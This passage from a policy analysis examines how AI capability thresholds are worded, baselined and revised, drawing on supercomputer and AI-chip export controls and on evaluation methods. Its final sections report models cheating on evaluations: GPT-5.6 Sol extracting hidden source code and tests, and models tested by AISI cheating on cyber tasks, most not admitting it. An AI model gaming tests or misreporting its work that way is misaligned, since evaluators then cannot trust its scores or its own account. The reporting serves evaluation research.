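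| OpenAI, High, cyber | Open | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the finding and use of "operationally relevant" flaws | Existing bottlenecks | Removes them | Open |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Nobody; the model works alone | Exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems; or carry out novel attacks from a broad goal | Open | "Many" systems, flaws of all severity levels | Tools, not specified |
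| Anthropic, known weapons (2025) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | 2023 baseline | "Significantly" | Open |
| Anthropic, advanced weapons (2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes | Develop weapons | 2023 baseline | "Substantially" | Those of such a programme |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause severe harm in set scenarios | Open | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Partly fixed by the type of actor |
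| Google DeepMind, cyber | Open | Carry out high-impact attacks | Open | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Open |

The companies are fairly specific about the task and often about the person, but much less so about how large the effect must be. They use words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially", so whoever runs the test has to choose the number. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, did include a number. To reach one cyber level, a model had to cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. The later wording is closer to what Google fears but harder to test, because the tester must now forecast harm.

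Even a detailed threshold can change meaning when people restate it. OpenAI's text for the Critical cyber level requires a model to work "without human intervention" against hardened critical systems. In September 2026, when the company placed its Astra model at that level, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a hint every few hours arguably meets the second description but not the first, and many well-protected systems aren't critical. The looser version may only be a plain-language summary for the public, but a difference like this could decide a court case about whether a company had obeyed its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so the next version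 may settle the wording.

Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research have clearer numbers. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has two tests. The first is a research agent better than any human scientist. The second is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. For example, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model would have to take about four weeks. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator, because the company would know it had crossed the threshold only after months of very fast progress.

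Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI abilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. Doubling the pace can require much more than doubling productivity. Suppose that progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power, and grows with the square root of each. If computing power stays the same, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only about 41%, and researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace. Testing against even the clarified version requires an agreed measure of overall AI ability and a way to separate the speed-up due to AI from the speed-up due to buying more chips.

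Anthropic had found similar gaps when it reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended, and it decided that its definition of the interval was ambiguous. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update. Both problems were minor, but they suggest that drafters should try a rule on a real model before giving it legal force.

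The thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). This independent review scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

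A low score partly reflects the demanding comparison, since AI companies have had a few years to develop their methods and aviation has had many decades. The graders also scored whether a commitment was on paper, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Several companies have since revised their frameworks. The finding on vagueness still matters for the law, because California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

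### Total ability or increase over a baseline

Rule R's cyber clause limits what a model can do in total, while the biological example limits how much the model adds to what people could already do. Total ability is simpler to measure because the test needs no comparison group, but a model can cross that kind of limit just by repeating what is in any library. Limiting the increase avoids this problem if the drafter chooses the baseline well.

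Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with internet search, 25% with a rival company's model, and 30% with a new model. The new model adds 25 points over internet search, which exceeds the 10-point limit, but only 5 points over the rival's model, which does not.

Companies have a reasonable argument for taking rival models into account. If anyone can already download an equally helpful model, keeping a new one off the market mostly hurts its developer and honest users. The risk that one more model adds is often called marginal risk. Some companies have gone further and asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a threat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes this approach, citing Meta. Under a literal reading of "uniquely", two equally dangerous models from different companies would both pass the test, because neither is the only one that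 enables the threat.

A baseline that includes the latest models also moves with every release. If five companies release models one after another, and each model raises the share of novices who succeed by 9 percentage points, that share goes from 5% to 50%, yet no single model adds 10 points. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

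A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021, prevents this. But a tester in 2026 can't give volunteers the internet of 2021 and can only approximate it by blocking AI tools. In time, almost every ordinary model may also exceed a limit set against old technology, so the limit would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones.

It is probably better to use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model crosses the threshold, and to consider rival models only when deciding what safeguards it needs. The developer then has to report and test the model even if strict safeguards can be shown to achieve little. Rival models should count only if a malicious person could use them to cause the harm in question. A rival's model that refuses such requests, or that the rival could withdraw next month, is a poor reason to release another without safeguards.

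In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different baseline for the most advanced systems. It calls for evolving limits on how smart AI becomes "relative to people", which could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI gives no number and does not define which people it means. If it means people working with AI tools, each improvement in AI also raises the limit. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, but someone would still have to decide what level of perplexity indicates that AI is too far ahead of people.

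### Ability as shipped or ability that can be drawn out

Besides giving a model tools or more time, a determined user can improve its performance by writing better prompts or training it further. The drafter has to decide whether the extra ability counts toward the limit.

Arms control faced the same problem with missiles. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial countries announced in 1987, is an agreement to limit exports of missiles and missile technology. Its strictest controls cover rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A missile can usually fly further with a lighter payload, so a seller could try to avoid these controls by advertising a heavy warhead and a short range. Under the regime, governments therefore have to take this trade-off into account. A missile that carries 800 kg for 250 km falls under the strictest controls if it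 could also carry 500 kg for 320 km. In the late 1980s, Iraq roughly doubled the range of its Soviet-made Scud missiles, partly by fitting lighter warheads.

The lesson for AI is to count what a buyer could readily get from the product, however it is labelled. OpenAI accepts this in principle and aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities". Companies do not always manage this. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts, though the company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

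An engineer can calculate how far a missile will fly with a lighter load, but nobody has a formula for what a model will do with better tools. Fuel also limits a missile's range, whereas enough further training could turn any weak model into a strong one and put it over the threshold. A workable rule therefore has to cap the effort it takes into account. It might count any ability that a skilled team can draw out in four weeks with no more than 1% of the original training computation. For the invented model M, trained with 6.8×10^25 FLOP, that would allow 6.8×10^23 FLOP of further training. The cap should depend on how people will get the model, since someone who can download it can retrain it freely, while a company that runs the model on its own computers can control what users change.

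### The model alone or with its safeguards

Safeguards can greatly change a test result. Suppose a model solves 20 of R's 80 tasks (25%) when its developer switches off its refusals, but only 4 (5%) with them on. Only the first score is over the limit.

Writers on AI policy use "capability threshold" in two senses. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put statements about thresholds to 166 experts. They defined a capability threshold by a model's capabilities together with adequate safeguards, and a red line by capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They noted that others use "capability threshold" for the capabilities alone, as most company frameworks do.

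Testing a model with its safeguards shows what an ordinary user will get, which matters most for a product that runs only on the developer's computers. But users find ways around safeguards, thieves may copy the model without them, and anyone who can download a model can usually train it to stop refusing. Similarly, the missile regime determines range without regard to operational restrictions, so a seller can't exempt a missile by limiting how the buyer may fly it.

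For a trigger, it makes sense to test the model without safeguards and judge the safeguards separately, as OpenAI's framework does. If safeguards could keep a model under the threshold, outsiders might never check whether they worked. R could work the same way. A model that solves 20 tasks when tested without refusals would need a licence, which the regulator could grant if the refusals held up. A ban is harder to justify on the ability alone, unless legislators believe that no safeguard would be good enough.

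### Drawing a line through a vague concept

A sceptic could accept this advice and still object that words such as "novice" and "hardened" have no precise boundary. One more day in a laboratory never turns a novice into an expert, so a six-month cut-off doesn't mark a real difference between people. This is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. If there is no fact about where dangerous ability begins, it seems arbitrary for a regulator to punish a developer because its model solved 16 tasks instead of 15.

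Lawmakers often deal with vague concepts like this by setting a fixed limit. People mature gradually, but most countries let them vote at 18 because testing each person's maturity would be slow, expensive and easy to abuse. The line is arbitrary for people close to it, and some sensible 17-year-olds lose out, but it isn't arbitrary for children of five or adults of forty. Similarly, it may be unclear whether a model that solves 15 tasks is dangerous, but a limit of 15 still separates a model that solves 2 from one that solves 60. Some developers near the limit will get the wrong result, and rule-makers should allow for this when they decide what crossing it leads to. Having to apply for a licence is tolerable in a borderline case, while a permanent ban might not be.

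The alternative is to keep the vague word and let a regulator or court apply it case by case, which American courts accept within limits. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a criminal sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing each crime and decide whether that was risky enough. The court did not doubt that a legislature may use a standard such as "substantial risk" when judges apply it to what somebody actually did. By that reasoning, "significantly helps a novice" is safer in a rule that requires testing the actual model than in one that requires officials to imagine what a typical model of its kind might do. Courts also usually tolerate vaguer wording when the penalty is civil rather than criminal.

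AI experts don't seem to insist on numbers either. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. The researchers also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but they do not list this among the points of general agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges in its November proposal that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

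A rule can combine a number with a vague standard. The number settles most cases with little effort, but a developer might adjust a model until it solves exactly 15 tasks while leaving it just as useful to an attacker. A drafter could therefore treat the number as a presumption, as the EU does with 10^25 FLOP. A model that solves 16 tasks would need a licence unless its developer showed that it gave attackers no significant help. If the regulator showed that a model that solves 15 did give attackers significant help, it could require a licence for that model too.

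## Setting the number and revising it: the record of export controls on computers and chips

After wording a limit, a drafter still has to choose its value. Rule R uses 10^26 FLOP and 15 tasks out of 80, and no reason is given for either number. American officials have faced this problem with computer exports since the 1980s, because the same fast computer can forecast the weather or help design a weapon. They have revised their export limits many times, first for supercomputers and then for AI chips.

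### The floor and the ceiling

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, worked out a method for the US government that starts from three conditions. A limit has a purpose only if some dangerous uses require a fast computer and some hostile country has the skill to pursue them. It works only if governments can also keep such computers out of that country's hands.

These conditions set a floor and a ceiling for a sensible limit. The floor is the performance that a hostile buyer can get anyway, either because nobody can track the machines or because the buyer's own country makes them. A lower limit would burden sellers without stopping buyers. The ceiling is the least performance needed for the dangerous uses above the floor. A higher limit would allow exports of machines capable of those uses. Once the floor rises above the ceiling, no limit can avoid both problems.

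Goodman and colleagues estimated the floor by looking at how many units of each computer its maker sold, how small it was, how many dealers handled it and whether an owner could add processors later. They assumed that a new machine became impossible to control about two years after its launch. This gave a floor of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second, calculated from a computer's hardware) in mid-1995.

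To set the ceiling, they asked engineers and military users for the least powerful computer that could do each job. Basic nuclear weapon design needed less computing power than the floor, so export controls could no longer prevent it. But one group of uses, including the design of acoustic sensors, needed at least about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of military operations needed at least about 10,000.

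A limit between about 5,000 and 7,000 Mtops therefore made sense. A cautious government could stay near the floor and control everything it was able to, while one more concerned about trade could go up to 7,000 and lose control over very few dangerous uses. The researchers expected the floor to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before 2000, so they recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year.

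The study took only about three months, and its main assumptions may have made the gap look too wide. Some computers probably became uncontrollable after one year, which would raise the floor. The ceiling may be too high because it came from American practice, and engineers with poorer equipment sometimes find methods that need less computing power.

### AI models that anyone can download

For AI, the floor is the capability of the best model that a malicious person can already download or copy, and the ceiling is the minimum capability needed for the feared misuse.

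Suppose, using invented figures, that the best downloadable model solves 8 of rule R's 80 tasks, and that specialists think a model begins to give criminals serious help at 24. R's limit of 15 then leaves a safety margin of 9 tasks between the level at which the rule-maker acts and the level it fears. If downloadable models gain one task a month, they exceed R's limit after 8 months and reach the feared level after 16. After that, withholding another model that solves 24 tasks does little to limit criminals, because they can already download one that solves as many.

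The floor can rise much more suddenly for AI than it did for computers. Makers sold millions of personal computers before officials gave up tracking them, but a single developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon and can't take them back. Releases in other countries can raise the floor too. In 1984 the United States could keep the floor low through an agreement with Japan, its main competitor in supercomputers. A similar agreement on AI would have to include every country whose developers might publish a strong enough model.

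A threshold can still be useful after the gap closes. Goodman and colleagues thought that a limit near the floor might trigger a closer look at individual sales. An AI threshold could similarly trigger a duty to warn the people who defend hospitals or power grids. Goodman and colleagues would also have kept controls where a buyer could do the same work on freely available machines only with great effort and uncertainty. By that reasoning, a downloadable model that needs weeks of expert adjustment doesn't fully replace one that works immediately. But a regulator who refuses a licence in order to prevent misuse should be able to show that the refusal will make misuse harder.

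### Supercomputer limits from 1991 to 2006

According to Georgia Tech's entry for *Building on the Basics*, the study was much of the basis for the new limits President Clinton announced in October 1995. The table shows how the limit moved. Its figures come from Goodman and colleagues and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006). From 1995, the figures are for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

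| Announced | Limit in Mtops | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | – |
| Late 1993 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, but unevenly. Officials left it at 7,000 Mtops for nearly four years, although the study had forecast that the floor would pass that level by 1997. They then raised it five times in two and a half years. By 2004 ordinary new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so many would have exceeded the 1995 limit.

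From 1995, military buyers in the same countries faced a limit of 2,000 Mtops, well below the study's floor. In 1997, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a Chinese military research institute allegedly bought an American computer from a Hong Kong distributor that had no export licence. The computer went back to the United States that November, after an official review discovered it.

Congress slowed revision through a defence law for 1998, which required the President to justify a higher notification level in a report and then wait six months before it took effect. Members of Congress had some reason to want an explanation. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Export Controls* that it couldn't assess the July 1999 limits because officials had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the words they used to justify the limits. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending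 the controls, since no meaningful standard was left, but the law required him to keep them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements.

Buyers could also link many small machines. Sixteen of the fastest ordinary desktops of 2004, none of which needed a licence, add up to 192,000 Mtops, just over the limit for a single computer. Linked machines do less than the sum of their speeds when they have to wait for one another's results, so sixteen desktops could replace a supercomputer for many jobs but not all. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already clustering smaller American computers, and the Mtops formula gave no way to rate such a network.

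The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced Mtops with weighted teraflops. The change followed an agreement among the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with military uses. The new measure counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which scientific simulations rely on. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. A machine with vector processors therefore reaches the limit at a third of the speed of one built from ordinary processors, which are harder to control.

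Revision was slow even with a better measure. The Wassenaar countries agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the President did not report to Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### Chips designed to stay under the line

The United States began to restrict exports of AI chips to China in 2022. Its rules measure a chip by total processing performance, or TPP:

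TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP stays the same. If a chip's TPP varies with the length of the numbers, the rule uses the highest value.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. The speeds below are from Nvidia's specifications. The H20's density assumes its chip is the same size as the H100's.

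| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | Area, mm² | Performance density | Speed of links to other chips, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 |

The October 2022 rule required a licence for a chip that reached both 4,800 on the processing measure and 600 GB/s in its links to other chips. The A100 was just above the first threshold and exactly at the second. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but avoided the rule because their links were slower. Slower links hurt Nvidia's customers less than slower processing would have.

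A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. A data-centre chip needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Both the A800 and the H800 therefore needed a licence.

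The density test deals with the old problem of linked machines. If a maker cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 3,958 but the same density, 19.4, so each would still need a licence. Ten equal chips would have a TPP of 1,583 each and would not need licences, though ten small chips linked together are slower and more expensive than one large one.

The 2023 rule also created a band below the licence line, in which exporters had to notify the government before certain sales. A chip was in this band if it had a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, met neither condition. Its TPP of 2,368 was about 1% too low for the first, and its density of 2.9 was too low for the second.

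The H20 calculates at only about 15% of the H100's speed, but it reads its memory faster, at about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. Memory speed matters because a chip generating an answer has to read the model's active parameters for every token. Suppose the invented model M consisted only of its 200 billion active parameters, stored in one byte each and spread over three chips. Serving one user at a time, three H20s could read them about 60 times per second and three H100s about 50 times, so the H20s would generate answers slightly faster. The H100 is still much better for training, where arithmetic usually takes most of the time.

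In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, as would any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. Officials reversed their position on sales that summer. By then, Chinese customers had been buying chips designed around American limits for more than two years.

### The H200 rule and the position in late 2026

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China if the US government received 25%, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalised the change in January 2026. A chip with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 GB/s still needs a licence for China, but officials now decide each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is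 well under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800 GB/s.

Under the rule, an exporter's total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must check samples from each shipment. The exporter must also show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

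In both 2022 and 2026, officials seem to have set the threshold by looking at products. The A100 was just above the 2022 threshold. AMD's MI325X, which the 2026 rule names as an example, is just below that rule's threshold, with a TPP of about 20,900 calculated from AMD's published speed. Neither threshold comes from a published estimate of what a dangerous use requires, so an outsider can't tell whether either is below the ceiling.

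The floor is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would give it a TPP of about 12,500. By that estimate, China could already make individual chips well above the 4,800 threshold. But Goodman and colleagues also asked how many machines a country could get, which matters here because an AI developer can do much less with a few thousand good chips than with a million.

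The number of chips matters a great deal. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If each did 10^15 operations per second at 40% use, together they could repeat model M's whole training in a little over two days. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. Members of Congress want to add chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

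Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries without importing any. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau released a rule to limit this. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre giving such a company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that already provide this much access have 90 days to get a licence.

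Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, they could perform about 9.5×10^24 operations in a year, just short of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training M on them would take about seven years. The rule adds up chips across data centres that share work, which makes it harder to avoid by linking small sites. A company might still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected centres. This would not help much with a single large training run, but the company could use those chips to run finished models for many users.

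The new rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The comment period runs until January 2027, so the number could still change.

### Who should be able to change the number

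The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This process should be quick, but the Commission has been slow to use it. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief governments on updating the threshold that September (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). In April 2026 it still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026), although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

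If the European threshold is outdated, it could be either too low or too high. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported revising it and letting providers rebut the presumption that their model is risky.

Industry pressure tends to push limits up. Every change to the supercomputer limit in the table was an increase, and Goodman and colleagues observed that officials put off reviews until companies complained loudly enough. Companies have a clear interest in a higher limit, while the people who might be safer under a lower one usually don't know it.

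California chose a yearly review and left the decision to its legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027. If legislators accepted its first recommendations at their usual pace, the new definitions would take effect in January 2028. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall by another two thirds during that wait, while the threshold stayed the same.

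An automatic index revises a threshold without a new decision each time. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and discussed indexing them. Goodman and colleagues later found that their floor was likely to stay close to the median speed of the world's 500 fastest listed computers for at least two years. Officials could have tied the limit to the speed of the computer ranked 250th on that list.

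The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied a similar idea to models. It restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted any closed model less powerful than the best model with public weights, so the limit would have risen as public models improved. The government never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, so nobody knows how well the comparison would have worked.

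The right index for a threshold depends on the rule's purpose. Tying the threshold to the best downloadable model makes sense for export controls, which achieve little once buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. The same index could exempt increasingly dangerous models from a duty to add safeguards. A threshold on training computation should fall as training methods become more efficient, but errors in the rate compound quickly. If a law cuts its threshold by a factor of 3 each year while efficiency only doubles, the threshold will be about five times too strict after four years.

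Developers also need to know the rules before they spend money. A company that starts a training run in March should not learn in August that the limit has been lowered and its run now exceeds it. One solution is to set the limit once a year and apply it only to training runs that start afterwards. The limit would then go out of date for about a year at most, which is tolerable if efficiency improves threefold in that time but not if it improves sixtyfold.

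The best arrangement is probably for a regulator to set the number on a fixed date every year and publish its estimates of the floor and the ceiling, with the legislature able to overrule it. If the regulator misses the date, a default adjustment in the law should take effect. Officials left the supercomputer limit at 7,000 for four years, which suggests that a review is easy to put off when skipping it has no consequence.

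### Making a limit harder to design around

If developers can predict a limit, they can also design systems to stay under it. Several measures reduce the benefit of doing this, but each has a drawback.

**Several metrics.** The January 2026 rule limits memory speed as well as TPP. Officials had previously ignored memory speed, so a chip like the H20 could increase it without limit. For R, a regulator could add a second set of tasks covering different skills. If exceeding any one limit is enough to require a licence, each extra metric catches more harmless products. If a product must exceed all of them, as in 2022, its maker can avoid the requirement by reducing whichever is cheapest to reduce. Even a single metric can catch products it wasn't meant for. The 2023 rule's TPP limit covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game card, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China.

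The 2023 rule's notification band let officials review chips just below the licence threshold. R could similarly require a developer to report a model that solves 10 to 15 tasks, without stopping its release. The developer would then gain less from lowering a score from 16 to 15. But a band creates more paperwork, and developers could aim for scores just below it, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 band.

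A **catch-all clause** lets a regulator restrict a product that stays within the numerical limits but defeats their purpose. The November 2026 rule lets the Bureau require a licence by telling a company that particular chips present an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, the restricted kind of data centre. This is the most flexible measure and the least predictable. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 inventory and orders after the government's notice in April 2025. The power also encourages lobbying, since one official's decision can be worth billions. A drafter can limit these problems by requiring written reasons and a quick appeal.

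According to its summary, the January 2026 rule sets a cut-off date by covering only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the government published it. A company can't design a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 and claim the easier review. The cut-off date almost completely blocks products designed to fall just under the threshold, but it favours companies that already had a suitable chip, and the eligible chips get older every year. It would suit R badly, because AI developers replace their models much more often than chip makers replace their chips.

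## Testing a model against the limit

A computer can produce a score on rule R's 80 cyber tasks in days, while testing a limit on how much a model helps novices in a laboratory may take months of work with volunteers. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers reduce the effort by starting with less demanding tests that compare a new model with older ones. They run more demanding tests only if the first ones leave doubt.

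In all these tests a high score is the worrying result, and it is usually easier to interpret than a low one. If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may only have lacked time, tools or good instructions.

### Question sets

In the cheapest tests, a model answers hundreds or thousands of written questions and a computer marks the answers. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, tests knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A developer can run such a test in hours and repeat it on unfinished versions of a model.

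A high score shows that the model can provide information an attacker might want, but not that a novice could use it. The novice would still have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the practical work. A low score can be more informative, as long as the testers have checked that the model wasn't refusing to answer. A model that gets basic virology wrong is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult laboratory procedure.

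Question sets are therefore better for triggering further testing than for triggering a ban. A developer can also use them to argue that a new model is safe because it scores consistently lower than a model that experts have judged safe. The Forum accepts this argument for models far below a threshold. The argument is weaker close to the threshold, because a small gain in score could accompany a large gain in dangerous ability.

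### Automated tasks and time horizons

Rule R uses the next type of test, in which the model performs a task and a computer checks the result. Most cyber tasks of this type are "capture the flag" exercises, where the model finds a weakness in a small system and retrieves hidden text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has used them since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such tasks suit a limit on total ability, but they test one skill at a time.

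Some evaluators convert the results into a time horizon. METR, a non-profit research group, gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It then fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon refers to human working time, and the model itself may need only minutes. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people 2.5 hours and on 20% of tasks that take them 40 hours. A rule therefore has to state the success rate as well as the length, since this model's horizon is 10 hours at 50% success but 2.5 hours at 80%.

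Time horizons suit thresholds about how much work AI can do alone, such as those for automated AI research. But they depend heavily on scoring, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others its submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

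| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding such attempts avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. For a limit on hacking, extracting hidden files from a test is arguably itself evidence of hacking ability.

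METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on scores from the company whose model METR was testing.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, so testers have to read the records of what a model did rather than rely on its own account.

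### Simulated environments

A real attack on a company takes dozens of steps in the right order, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the sequence. AISI therefore tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that starts with exploring the network and ends with controlling all of it. AISI estimates people would need 20 hours to complete it.

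In April 2026 AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The model completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed it. Mythos Preview would have been over a limit of one complete attack in ten attempts, but under a limit of five.

It would not have stayed there for long. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

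Failures in such a long test can be hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office computers, so the attempt gave almost no information about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

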